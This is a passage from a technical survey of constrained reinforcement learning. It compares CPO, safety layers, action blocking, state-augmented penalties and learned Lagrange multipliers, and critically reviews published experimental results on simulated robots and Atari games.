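| 1.5 above | (−1, 0) | −4 | None | 0.5 above |

In the last row, no step inside the trust region can bring the cost down to the limit. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and reduces the cost as fast as the trust region allows:

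x = −√(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b.

After either kind of step, the algorithm checks the sampled estimates of the cost and the divergence, and shortens the step if they break the constraints.

CPO also has a Lagrange multiplier, ν, which appears in the direction of its ordinary step, H⁻¹(g − νb). CPO recomputes ν from scratch at every update, whereas a primal-dual method adds a small correction to the previous value. In the table, ν moves from 0 to 6.25 as soon as the measured cost requires it. A primal-dual multiplier with a learning rate of 0.1 would rise by only 0.06 per update if the cost exceeded its limit by 0.6.

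Achiam and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated robots, using the same kind of trust region for both. In one task, a four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe strip. The primal-dual method roughly met the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and the constraint cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler robot within its limit but could substantially reduce the return.

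CPO brought the cost close to its limit and held it there. Most of these curves plot a stricter cost than the original, because the algorithm added to each step's cost a learned model's estimate of the probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state. This addition left a margin for errors and warned the robot before it crossed the boundary. Without it, CPO still nearly satisfied the original limit.

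### Why CPO's bound allows violations

The trust region limits how wrong the predicted cost can be. If the current policy and the next one are related by the exact update, the next policy's cost satisfies

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)².

Here ε_C is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. It is large if the new policy behaves much more or less dangerously than the old one in even one state.

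With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times ε_C. If each step has a cost of 0 or 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100. With a limit of 25, the bound therefore rules out no policies once ε_C is above about 0.05. For ε_C = 0.1, reducing the permitted excess to 1 unit would require a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which would allow almost no change to the policy at each update.

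The bound describes the worst case, and CPO's typical excess in the experiments was much smaller. But the bound applies only to the exact update, while the algorithm uses linear approximations and sampled data. It also does not cover the recovery steps CPO takes when the approximate update has no solution, and it limits only the expected cost, not the cost of single episodes.

Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update that would keep every policy's expected cost within the limit. It adds β√KL to the predicted cost, with β large enough for this term to cover the greatest possible prediction error. For γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 0.1, β is about 1,400. If its predicted cost stayed the same, a policy 5 units below its limit could move by a KL divergence of only about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. The ordinary trust region with δ = 0.01 permits a divergence nearly 800 times as large. They chose the ordinary trust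 region because it allows larger steps.

The stricter guarantee requires exact costs and advantages and a first policy that already meets the limit. An agent that learns from samples can only estimate these costs and advantages. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 20, their average over 25 episodes has a standard error of 4, so a measured average cost of 24 is weak evidence that the true average cost is below 25.

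### Correcting actions before they take effect

Another approach lets the policy propose any action, then filters each action before it reaches the motors. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) calls this filter a safety layer. The layer uses a linear approximation of how the action affects the safety signal in the current state, so it can calculate the corrected action with a formula instead of searching for it.

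For one constraint, suppose the predicted cost of the next state is c̄(s) + g(s)·a, and its limit is d. The smallest change to a proposed action a that satisfies the constraint is

a′ = a − μg(s), with μ = max(0, c̄(s) + g(s)·a − d) / |g(s)|².

The multiplier μ is zero if the proposed action is already safe. Suppose a spaceship approaches a wall, c̄ is 0.3, g is 0.5 and the limit is 0.5. A thrust of 0.8 has a predicted cost of 0.7, which is 0.2 too high. The formula gives μ = 0.8 and reduces the thrust to 0.4, which brings the predicted cost down to 0.5. μ depends only on the current state and proposed action, whereas the multipliers in the earlier sections build up over training.

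Dalal and colleagues showed the corrections in a video of a spaceship learning to fly through a corridor, colouring the ship a deeper red when the multiplier was larger. Early in training, the layer steered the ship away from the walls. The ship turned red less often as training went on because the policy had learned the same manoeuvres, though the video doesn't measure the change.

To protect the first episode, the layer must have good estimates of c̄(s) and g(s) before training begins. A designer can derive them from physics or fit them to earlier data, but collecting that data may be dangerous. In the two-corridor example, the estimates would need to reflect which corridor has the stairs.

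Predicting only the next state is also not enough for some hazards. If a car needs five steps to brake before a wall, a filter that predicts one step ahead will intervene too late to prevent a crash, after the car has left the viability kernel. The designer can avoid this by placing the limit further from the wall, but must know the braking distance.

### Blocking actions compared with penalising them

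If the available actions form a short list, the filter can reject the forbidden ones. Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, compared such a filter with reward penalties on Atari games. They wrote each constraint as a finite automaton, which reads one symbol per step and records how much of a forbidden pattern has occurred. One rule, against "dithering", forbids moving left, right, left, right or the reverse. After left, right, left, the automaton is one symbol away from a violation.

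With blocking, the agent picks its preferred action and the program checks where that action would take the automaton. If the action would complete the forbidden pattern, the program tries the agent's next-best action, and continues until it finds one that would not. With penalties, the agent can break the rule but loses 0.001 to 0.01 points of reward for each violation. In both cases, the agent also observes the automaton's state, so it can learn when a violation is near.

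After the agents had trained for 10 million steps, Quint and colleagues counted violations over 100,000 evaluation steps. The table gives the average number of violations per 100 steps.

| Game and rule | Ordinary agent | Penalty with the fewest violations | Blocking in training only | Blocking in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout: no long runs in one direction | 13.59 | 0.45 | 0.092 | 0 |
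| Breakout: no dithering | 0.12 | 0.0008 | 0.0073 | 0 |
| Breakout: keep the paddle near the ball | 13.40 | 6.15 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Seaquest: no long runs in one direction | 9.74 | 2.71 | 8.30 | 0 |
| Seaquest: no dithering | 1.61 | 0.081 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Space Invaders: no long runs in one direction | 10.88 | 5.39 | 14.62 | 0 |
| Space Invaders: keep away from bullets | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders: no dithering | 0.53 | 0 | 0.008 | 0 |

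The zeros in the last column follow from the design, because under all these rules the agent always had at least one permitted action and the automaton could recognise a violation before it happened. Quint and colleagues acknowledge that the program might have to look further ahead if the agent could be left with no permitted action. Penalties usually reduced violations by a large factor, but in five of the eight cases they still left more than one violation per 2,000 steps.

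Blocking had mixed effects on the score. In Breakout, the agent that had to keep its paddle near the ball averaged 218 points with blocking in both training and evaluation, while the ordinary agent averaged 272. The agent penalised for breaking the rule scored 315, but broke it about six times per 100 steps. In Seaquest, the agent scored 2,285 points when dithering was blocked in both training and evaluation, and 1,609 with the penalty that led to the fewest violations.

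An agent can also come to depend on the filter. When Quint and colleagues blocked long runs during training in Space Invaders but removed the block for evaluation, the agent broke the rule more often than one trained without a filter. This was probably because the filter spared the agent the consequences of its forbidden choices, so it had no need to stop preferring them. The agent had mostly learned to comply with several other rules, but a designer can't assume that a policy trained behind a filter is safe without it.

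The Atari counts don't include penalised agents' violations during training. The study measured these in a separate test on twelve Safety Gym tasks, in which PPO-Lagrangian received an extra input showing how close the robot was to a hazard. With this input, the cost rate over the whole of training fell in eleven of the twelve tasks. In one task, where a robot pushes a box, the cost rate fell from 54% to 6% of an unconstrained robot's, while the return fell from 69% to 55% of that robot's. The extra input made it easier to learn what was dangerous, but the agent still had to incur costs to learn it.

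### Adding the cost so far to the state

A limit on each episode's total cost adds a complication, because whether an action is acceptable depends on the cost already incurred. A robot with a budget of 4 units can take a 3-unit shortcut at the start of an episode, but not after it has used 2. If its state contains only its position, the policy receives the same input in both situations. State augmentation solves this by adding the cost incurred so far to the state.

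Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, combine this extra input with a penalty that applies only to episodes over budget. If C_t is the cost spent before step t, c_t is the cost of that step and d is the budget, the agent receives

- r_t as long as C_t + c_t ≤ d,
- r_t − λ(C_t + c_t)/γ^t at the step that first exceeds the budget,
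- r_t − λc_t/γ^t at every later step.

Dividing by γ^t cancels the discounting, so an episode's total penalty is zero if its total cost is within the budget and λ times its total cost otherwise. With a budget of 4, an episode that costs 4 has no penalty and one that costs 5 has a penalty of 5λ. A variant penalizes only the excess, which would be λ here. The division also makes late penalties large for the critic. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for an overrun at step 200 is about 7.5 times its nominal size in the reward.

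Jiang and colleagues illustrate the scheme with three routes and a budget of 4. Two routes earn 8 and cost 5, and the third earns 3 and costs 3. The agent must choose each route with probability at least 0.1. An ordinary penalty makes the third route best only when 3 − 3λ exceeds 8 − 5λ, so λ must be above 2.5. The new penalty leaves the third route's reward at 3, so any λ above 1 is enough.

Both penalties then lead to the same policy, which takes the third route 80% of the time and earns 4 on average. Its expected cost is 3.4 when calculated from the listed costs, although the paper gives 3.8. If the limit applies only to the average, a better policy takes an expensive route half the time, which earns 5.5 at an expected cost of exactly 4. Neither penalty leads to this policy, because each gives a score that is linear in the probabilities, as in the one-state example. State augmentation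 therefore doesn't solve the problem of meeting an average limit exactly.

Jiang and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large λ gives a policy whose expected cost is within the budget, and they present this as an advantage over primal-dual methods. But a very large ordinary penalty does the same whenever a feasible policy exists, since the agent then minimises its cost. In practice, an ordinary penalty keeps pushing the cost down even after the agent is within the budget. A robot with a huge torque penalty stands still, whereas their method lets it use torque freely as long as each episode stays within the budget.

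The theorem requires λ to be at least G/φ. G is how much more return the agent could get by ignoring the budget than by following the best policy that never exceeds it. φ is the budget minus the largest expected cost that any policy can incur through its within-budget episodes. In the one-state example, G is 1 and φ is 0.3, so the theorem requires a λ of at least 3.3, although any λ above 1 works. If some policy always spends its budget exactly, φ is zero and the theorem gives no finite penalty.

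For a limit on single episodes, the relevant results are in an earlier version of the paper, *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023). To keep the probability of exceeding the budget below α, it is enough that

λ ≥ G/(αd).

If ignoring the budget would add 50 to the return and the budget is 2, any λ of 2,500 or more keeps this probability at or below 1%. An infinite penalty gives the best policy that never exceeds the budget, if such a policy exists. The paper's example is an electric car that must not run out of charge before it reaches a station. As with the other large penalties, these theorems describe the optimal policy, not how many episodes the agent needs to find it.

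The experiments tested two algorithms, Safe DQN and Safe SAC. Safe DQN uses the augmented state and the penalty. It cuts λ by 5% whenever all recent episodes stayed within the budget, down to a minimum value, and never raises it. Safe SAC also limits its choice to actions for which the cost so far plus the predicted future cost fits the budget, so its results don't measure the effect of the penalty alone.

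On an 8 × 8 grid with costly pits and a budget of 2, both algorithms met the average limit after about 1,000 episodes. Two earlier methods exceeded it, one of them with more than twice the permitted cost. On two navigation tasks with a budget of 15, Safe SAC had the highest return among the methods within the limit. CPO had a similar return but exceeded the limit. These results are averages over five runs. The comparisons use average costs, so they don't show how many individual episodes went over budget.

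Safe DQN was less reliable in the 2023 version's additional tests. On a task with a puddle in the agent's path, it always stayed within the cost limit but never reached its goal. That version also notes that the initial and minimum values of λ may need tuning for each environment. On the grid, fixed coefficients of 1, 5 and 10 all worked well, while 0.001 had almost no effect.

### A multiplier for every state

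A limit on the total violation in each episode still lets the agent choose when to violate the constraint. For a constraint that must hold in every state, a large enough fixed penalty can be sufficient in a deterministic system, but a designer may prefer to learn the penalty's size. A single multiplier is poorly suited to this because a value high enough for a cliff edge may make the agent too cautious in an open field. The natural extension is to use a separate multiplier λ(s) for each state.

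*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, by Jiaming Zhang and colleagues, measures the danger of a state by F(s), the discounted number of unsafe steps that will follow it under the current policy. F(s) is zero exactly when the agent will never enter an unsafe state. The ideal update raises each multiplier separately:

λ(s) ← max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)).

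A robot with continuous position and speed has infinitely many states, so a neural network has to output the multiplier for each state. Earlier methods trained this network by gradient ascent, which changes its weights w in proportion to the average of F(s)∇λ_w(s). But raising the multiplier in one state also raises it in similar states.

Suppose the network is linear, and its input features are (1, 0) at a cliff edge and (0.8, 0.6) at a safe spot nearby. All multipliers start at zero, and F is 1 at the edge and 0 at the safe spot. One gradient step of size 1 changes the weights to (1, 0), which gives a multiplier of 1 at the edge and 0.8 at the safe spot. The robot now avoids the safe spot too. Data from the safe spot can't correct this error, because F is zero there and adds nothing to the gradient.

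Forgetting causes the opposite error. Once the policy avoids a hazard, the training data contain fewer examples of it, and updates for other states can erase the multiplier that kept the agent away. The policy may then return to the hazard. Both errors add to the oscillations that even a single multiplier can cause.

ALaM, a method by Jiaming Zhang and colleagues, first calculates the ideal new multiplier for each sampled state, then trains the network to reproduce those values. In the example, the targets are 1 at the edge and 0 at the safe spot, and weights of (1, −4/3) fit both. An output of 0.8 at the safe spot now counts as an error, so the safe spot matters as much as the edge.

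ALaM also adds a squared penalty, (ρ/2)F(s)², to the policy's objective. The effective coefficient for reducing the danger of a state is then λ(s) + ρF(s), which rises as soon as F(s) does. For example, if λ(s) is still 0, a state with F(s) = 0.4 and ρ = 5 has a coefficient of 2. The algorithm increases ρ by 1% when the overall violation is too large, up to a maximum of 5.

The convergence proof assumes that the network can represent every multiplier exactly and that each policy update finds the true optimum. It also requires the return to be concave in the policy and F to be convex in it. The example of the robot at the stream showed that returns generally are not concave in the policy. Jiaming Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the usual solution, rewriting the problem in terms of state-action frequencies, is hard to extend to infinitely many constraints.

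The researchers tested ALaM on eight simulated tasks with five random seeds each, training the policy with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that rewards random behaviour. ALaM had the best combination of return and cost after scores were scaled to make tasks comparable. A single multiplier and a multiplier network trained by gradient ascent both oscillated strongly. Two methods for stabilising a single multiplier reduced the oscillations but often lowered the return. Replacing only ALaM's regression with gradient ascent increased the oscillations, which supports the researchers' explanation.

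The learned multipliers also varied sensibly across states. In a navigation task, they were high in and around the obstacles, and this region expanded as the robot's speed and braking distance grew. The gradient-trained network instead gave high values almost everywhere at high speed.

To avoid overly cautious policies, the researchers allowed F(s) in these experiments to reach a tolerance, 0.1 by default, rather than requiring it to be zero. With γ = 0.99, F(s) reaches 0.1 if there is a 10% chance of a single unsafe step right away, or if one unsafe step is certain about 230 steps in the future. ALaM had fewer violations during training than the gradient-trained network, but it still had some because it learns what is dangerous from the costs it incurs.

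### What each method requires and protects

The table assumes that the agent can observe its costs. "Protection" means that the method limits violations by design; the term excludes reductions seen only in experiments.

| Method | Prior knowledge needed | What the limit protects | Protection during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned multiplier on expected cost | None | The average over episodes | No |
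| CPO | A feasible first policy, to start within the limit | The average cost of each policy | Approximate, with a loose worst-case bound |
| CPO's stricter theoretical update | A feasible first policy and exact costs and advantages | The average cost of each policy | Yes |
| Action correction | A model of how actions change the safety signal | Each step | Yes, where the model is accurate and a safe correction exists |
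| Action blocking | A rule that identifies forbidden actions, and a permitted action at every step | Each step | Yes, while the filter is on |
| Penalties on augmented states | None, but the penalty must be large enough | The average or, with a very large penalty, nearly every episode | No |
| State-wise multipliers | A test for unsafe states | Every state visited, up to the chosen tolerance | No |

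## Experiments comparing fixed penalties with learned multipliers

A designer can limit average cost with either a fixed penalty or a learned multiplier, and neither requires a model of the environment or a list of forbidden actions. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that a fixed penalty is often the wrong default when the limit is non-negotiable. The paper is about deep learning in general, where the penalty is an extra term in a network's training loss, and it gives three reasons.

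One problem is that there may be no coefficient that leads to the constrained optimum, as in the one-state example. Their own example minimises cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below a limit. The penalised minimum is at x = π/2 for any coefficient below 1, which breaks the limit, and at x = 0 for any coefficient above 1, which leaves the whole allowance unused.

Another reason is the cost of finding a good coefficient by trial and error, with a full training run for each attempt.

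The remaining reason is accountability. Lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes the requirement but looks like ordinary tuning, whereas raising a limit from 25 to 30 is a visible change that someone can object to. With a fixed penalty, a language model that must never give unsafe responses might give a few because doing so makes it slightly more helpful, even though nobody decided to allow that tradeoff.

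Ramirez and colleagues also list counterarguments. A penalty may fit the problem better if the quantity is a preference with no clear threshold. Fixed penalties are practical because they leave the standard training code unchanged, and moderate tuning often gives adequate results. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge. A model can also meet its limit on the training data and exceed it on new data, though Ramirez and colleagues reply that penalties don't prevent this either.

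They respond to the claim that fixed penalties are adequate by arguing that an acceptable trade-off is not the same as meeting a requirement. But a well-tuned penalty can also meet a requirement, and experiments can measure how often it does so and how much tuning it takes.

### Two small tests outside reinforcement learning

Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to classify handwritten digits with at most 50% of its weights active. They used bisection to search for the penalty coefficient. A coefficient of 0.001 left 84.5% of the weights active, and a coefficient of 1 left 25.3%. After five more runs they reached 0.221, which left 50.5% active, within their tolerance of one percentage point. The search took seven training runs, whereas they cite earlier work in which a constrained method needed only one.

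However, the training accuracy was between 99.96% and 100% in all seven runs. The network trained with a coefficient of 1 was already as accurate on the training data as the last one, and it was well within the limit. A designer who only needed a network below 50% could have stopped there. Landing close to a chosen level took seven runs, which is worthwhile only if staying far below that level hurts performance.

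In the other test, a classifier had to separate 400 points into two classes while giving one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 values, zero and 19 from 0.0001 to 100, each about 2.15 times the one before, both as penalty coefficients and as learning rates for a multiplier. No penalty coefficient brought the average within one percentage point of 70%. A coefficient of 1 gave 54%, and the next one, 2.15, gave 75%. Of the learning rates, 15 reached the target, and the five smallest failed because the multiplier grew too slowly or, at zero, not at all. At the target, the classifier trained with a multiplier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the one trained with a penalty coefficient of 2.15.

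The learned multiplier settled at 1.83, inside the gap between 1 and 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might find a coefficient there that works. The test therefore shows that a penalty coefficient has to be set far more precisely than a multiplier's learning rate, but it doesn't rule out a fixed penalty that reaches the target. The learned multiplier added only about 5% to the classifier's training time and under 2% to the digit network's.

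A learned multiplier can still need tuning. On the cos x problem, the plain update didn't converge, so Ramirez and colleagues had to add damping with a large enough coefficient.

### Early experiments on simulated robots

In 2018, Tessler and colleagues compared RCPO with fixed penalties on six simulated robots. Each robot trained for a million steps with a 25% limit on average torque. The table gives the torque and the reward at the end of training.

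| Robot | λ = 0 | λ = 0.00001 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 100 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 37.4%, 65 | 32.8%, 17 | 2.4%, 12 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3,364 | 28.4%, 3,199 | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 31.4%, 1,768 | 15.7%, 866 | 14.3%, 329 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.1%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 30.5%, 119 | 24.3%, 606 |
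| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 40.8%, 2,462 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 35.9%, 1,234 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 16.7%, 957 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

Tessler and colleagues conclude that RCPO found a feasible or nearly feasible policy for every robot. They also conclude that it outperformed the feasible fixed penalties on every robot except Walker2d, although they call the Hopper result unclear. But they count a result as valid only if it is at or below the limit, and by that rule RCPO failed on three of the six robots, with 25.2%, 26% and 26.7% torque. Its clearest successes were on Swimmer and Humanoid. None of the fixed coefficients met the limit on Humanoid.

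The coefficients tested are too far apart to show much about fixed penalties in general. Raising the coefficient 10,000-fold, from 0.00001 to 0.1, reduced HalfCheetah's torque from 40.8% to 13.9% and its reward from 2,462 to about zero. A coefficient in between, such as 0.001, might have matched RCPO, but Tessler and colleagues didn't report one. On Ant, a coefficient of 0.1 did almost as well as RCPO.

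On Walker2d, the robot with λ = 0.1 earned more than RCPO's while using about half the torque. The robot with no penalty earned 3,364 while using 24.6% torque, which is within the limit. RCPO's robot earned less than a fifth of that reward. Perhaps its torque exceeded the limit earlier in training and λ rose, and the robot then settled into a poor gait.

Other results are also odd, such as Humanoid using more torque with a coefficient of 100 than with no penalty. Tessler and colleagues give no error bars for these final results, so readers can't tell which differences are due to chance.

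*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam et al.) tested fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50. When a four-legged robot was trained to run in a circle with a coefficient of 1, it earned reward but incurred a massive cost. With a coefficient of 5, it minimised its cost and never learned to earn any reward. The paper's algorithm, CPO, kept the cost close to the limit and still earned reward, so policies between these extremes existed.

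This test compared fixed penalties with CPO, not with a slowly learned multiplier. Its result also has two possible explanations. The return-cost frontier may have a nearly straight stretch, in which case a small change in the coefficient moves the best policy from one end of the stretch to the other. Or the robot with a coefficient of 5 may have learned to avoid all cost before it learned to run. Three coefficients aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

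### Searching over several penalties at once

Tuning becomes harder when an agent has several requirements, because the designer has to choose the coefficients together. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) measured this on a navigation task meant to resemble the control of video-game characters. The agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy from running out 99% of the time. Each penalty could take seven values, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and each combination needed its own training run.

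With only the marker requirement, all seven agents met it, and many also reached the goal well. A fixed penalty was adequate here because looking at the marker hardly interfered with the task. Avoiding lava interfered much more. With both requirements, only 2 of the 49 penalty combinations gave a feasible policy that performed well. With all three, none of the 343 did.

As an alternative, Roy and colleagues gave each requirement a cost of 1 at every step where the agent broke it and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the fraction of steps where the agent breaks the requirement, so the designer can write "lava at most 1% of the time" as a limit of 0.01. With costs on an arbitrary scale, designers may first have to train an unconstrained agent to find a reasonable limit. Roy and colleagues used a separate multiplier for each requirement and trained the policy with soft actor-critic.

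Roy and colleagues tested this approach on five requirements, adding limits on speed and on time off the ground. The agent learned the task and met the requirement when they imposed only one at a time. When they imposed all five, it met every requirement but never learned to reach the goal. It had settled on a trivial behaviour that it could hardly change without violating one of them.

They solved this by adding a constraint that the agent must reach its goal in 99% of episodes. The agent could then break the other limits while it learned the task, but it eventually satisfied all of them. It learned faster when the multiplier for this success constraint could also increase the weight of the ordinary reward. The same approach worked on a much larger map with four requirements and a success rate of at least 80%, although training took up to 50 million steps.

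The comparison with fixed penalties is uneven. The agents with all five constraints trained for 10 million steps, while the fixed-penalty agents trained for only 3 million and had no success constraint. Even so, the search over three penalties used about a billion steps in total, while five runs of the constrained agent used 50 million. The 50 million excludes any experiments Roy and colleagues needed to arrive at the success constraint.

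They also found that learned multipliers can ruin training. To simulate a constraint that takes a long time to learn, they first prohibited the agent from touching the ground, which is impossible, then switched to a feasible limit after 7.5 million steps. The agent kept violating the constraint, so the multiplier kept growing. The policy updates grew larger, the critic's error diverged and performance collapsed.

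Roy and colleagues prevented the collapse by normalising the multipliers:

λ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(a₀) + Σ_j exp(z_j)).

Training adjusts the numbers z_k, while a₀ is a constant. The reward gets the remaining weight, 1 − Σ λ_k. No weight can exceed 1, however long a violation lasts. With a single constraint, this is the same as dividing by 1 + λ, as Stooke and colleagues do, with λ = exp(z − a₀). The normalised agent stayed stable throughout. However, the reward's weight shrinks towards zero while the agent is violating its constraints, which is partly why Roy and colleagues needed the success constraint.

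Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing often means that no policy can satisfy the constraint. A fixed coefficient gives no such warning, so a designer who sees the constraint violated may keep trying larger coefficients.

### Return-cost frontiers on eight tasks

Spoor and colleagues carried out a much larger comparison, with 2,480 training runs of 35 million steps each. Four of their eight tasks, called Circle, Goal, Button and Push, involve a simple robot that moves on a flat surface and must avoid certain objects or areas. In the other four, the simulated robots Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant run forward as fast as they can while staying under a speed limit.

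Spoor and colleagues used 2,000 of the runs to map the return-cost frontiers with 25 fixed coefficients. For each coefficient, they averaged the return and cost over the last 5% of training to get one point on the curve, then smoothed the curve. The remaining 480 runs compared three methods at two cost limits per task. For each limit, they found the coefficient λ* at which the smoothed cost curve crossed the limit, and trained ten agents with the coefficient fixed at λ*. They trained another ten with the ordinary gradient rule for the multiplier and ten with the PID rule.

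Spoor and colleagues rescaled the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient in all their runs, so using a fixed λ in this study is not quite the same as subtracting λc from the reward. If the reward gradient is three times as long as the cost gradient, λ = 2 acts like an ordinary coefficient of 6, and this ratio changes during training. The rescaling let them use the same range of coefficients, from 0.1 to 10, on every task. It probably also made fixed penalties easier to tune than usual.

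The frontiers had different shapes. On Circle, the return rose steeply up to a cost of about 20 and then levelled off, so tightening the limit from 100 to 50 sacrifices little return, but going well below 20 sacrifices a lot. On Button, the slope was roughly constant. On Hopper, the curve was steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter from there to 300, and steep again beyond that.

The true frontier is concave when the agent may choose at random between policies, so it can't have the shape measured on Hopper. The measured curve therefore shows the returns PPO reached in training, possibly distorted by noise and smoothing, rather than the best attainable. The measured frontier also depends on the algorithm. In a preliminary test on Circle, Spoor and colleagues found a worse trade-off with soft actor-critic than with PPO.

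### Which methods met the limit

The study includes 16 combinations of a task and a limit. In the table, a method counts as exceeding the limit if its average cost over ten runs is above it. The last row shows how often each method had the highest return among those that met the limit.

| | Fixed λ* | Gradient rule | PID rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost above the limit | 7 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
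| Largest excess | 27% | 11% | 175% |
| Best feasible method | 2 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

On Goal, no method met the cost limit of 25. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently best, and that the ranking depends on both the task and the limit. These counts could easily change with new runs, because some violations are tiny compared with the variation between runs. On Push, for example, the gradient rule's average cost was 25.35 with a standard deviation of 2.37, against a limit of 25.

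The individual results are more informative. Each cell below gives the average return, followed by the average cost, with standard deviations.

| Task and limit | Fixed λ* | Gradient rule | PID rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 25 | 45.2 ± 1.1; 4.8 ± 3.9 | 41.8 ± 10.3; 19.9 ± 7.7 | 46.1 ± 1.0; 23.4 ± 6.6 |
| Goal, 10 | 5.8 ± 2.8; 8.5 ± 4.8 | 6.6 ± 3.1; 9.1 ± 2.5 | 22.3 ± 1.6; 27.5 ± 2.1 |
| Goal, 25 | 23.8 ± 0.9; 25.5 ± 1.8 | 22.8 ± 1.9; 25.5 ± 0.6 | 24.7 ± 0.7; 30.8 ± 2.0 |
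| Walker2d, 25 | 2,669 ± 61; 3.0 ± 3.8 | 3,128 ± 77; 22.6 ± 5.6 | 3,132 ± 82; 29.8 ± 12.7 |
| HalfCheetah, 400 | 4,089 ± 1,972; 284 ± 428 | 2,940 ± 534; 315 ± 191 | 3,366 ± 818; 387 ± 62 |
| Ant, 25 | −2,602 ± 6,697; 0.5 ± 1.0 | 3,387 ± 23; 27.8 ± 5.0 | 3,332 ± 73; 18.6 ± 7.6 |
| Ant, 400 | 4,023 ± 982; 506 ± 296 | 2,727 ± 1,055; 323 ± 163 | 2,204 ± 4,392; 377 ± 132 |

In the twelve combinations with a limit of 10 or 25, average costs ranged from 2% to 119% of the limit with fixed coefficients and from 78% to 111% with the gradient rule. With a fixed coefficient and a limit of 25, all four running robots ended with costs far below the limit. This reduced the return on Walker2d, where the gradient rule used most of the allowance and earned 17% more. On Ant, some of the runs with a fixed coefficient must have failed badly, because the average return was negative.

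Spoor and colleagues attribute such misses to the smoothing of the frontier. If so, their λ* is only an estimate, and a designer who saw a cost of 0.5 against a limit of 25 would lower the coefficient and train again. The study therefore tests one way of choosing a fixed coefficient and doesn't establish the best result a fixed penalty can give. Still, λ* often missed the cost limit even though it was chosen using 250 training runs per task.

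The HalfCheetah results with a cost limit of 400 suggest why choosing a coefficient from an average is unreliable. With λ fixed, the average cost was 284, with a standard deviation of 428. The average was within the limit, and the fixed penalty was the best method here by Spoor and colleagues' criterion. But three runs with a cost of about 930 and seven with a cost near zero would give almost exactly these figures, and in that case three of the ten agents would have had more than twice the permitted cost.

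The gradient rule's average cost came close to the limit partly because its updates tend to keep the average there even when the costs of individual policies vary widely. The last 5% of training contains about 87 updates, so an average cost of 24.5 over that period doesn't show that the final policy is within the limit of 25.

The PID rule hardly responded to the limit on Goal, where its cost was 27.5 with a limit of 10 and 30.8 with a limit of 25. Spoor and colleagues tested only one PID setting, which may have been too slow for this task. The coefficient on the accumulated excess was 0.0001, so an excess of 17 would add 0.0017 to λ at each update, or about 3 over the 1,750 updates in a run. The PID rule's seven violations are therefore weak evidence about PID control in general.

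Some of the returns depended more on how well PPO learned than on the limits. When the limit for Ant rose from 25 to 400, the gradient rule's return fell from 3,387 to 2,727, although loosening a limit can't lower the best attainable return. On Hopper, the same change raised the gradient rule's cost from 25 to 358, but its return stayed at about 1,683.

Spoor and colleagues recommend testing every method at several limits, with at least one on a steep part of the frontier and one on a flatter part. They list 17 recommended combinations of task and limit. Only five of these are among the 16 combinations they tested, so the ranking of the methods on the other 12 recommended combinations is still unknown.

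### The cost of the search and the quality of the policy

A fixed penalty can be worse than a learned multiplier because a good coefficient takes a lot of computation to find, or because even a good coefficient gives a worse policy. The experiments support the first explanation much more strongly. In seven of Spoor and colleagues' 16 combinations, the fixed penalty and the gradient rule both met the limit, and the fixed penalty had the higher average return in four of those seven. Several of these differences in return are smaller than the variation between runs. The gradient rule's advantage in the study was that it met the limit more often, not that its policies were better when they met it.

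On Circle with a limit of 25, the fixed penalty gave an average return only 2% below the best method's, at about a fifth of the cost. If any reduction in cost is valuable, that is arguably the best result of the three. If costs below 25 make no difference to safety, the PID rule did slightly better. Either way, the fixed penalty was adequate, which supports the counterargument.

The number of training runs needed to find a coefficient depends on how the designer searches and what counts as success. Spoor and colleagues' sweep used 250 runs per task, though 25 would have covered each coefficient once, and Ramirez and colleagues' bisection took seven runs. Bisection relies on the constraint cost falling steadily as the coefficient rises, and this trend is harder to see when runs with the same coefficient differ as much as they did on HalfCheetah. Having several requirements makes the search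 harder because the number of coefficient combinations multiplies.

A learned multiplier also has settings, but the evidence suggests they need less precise tuning. Spoor and colleagues used the same starting value and learning rate for the gradient rule in all 16 combinations, and the rule never exceeded a limit by more than 11% on average. The rescaled gradients probably helped.

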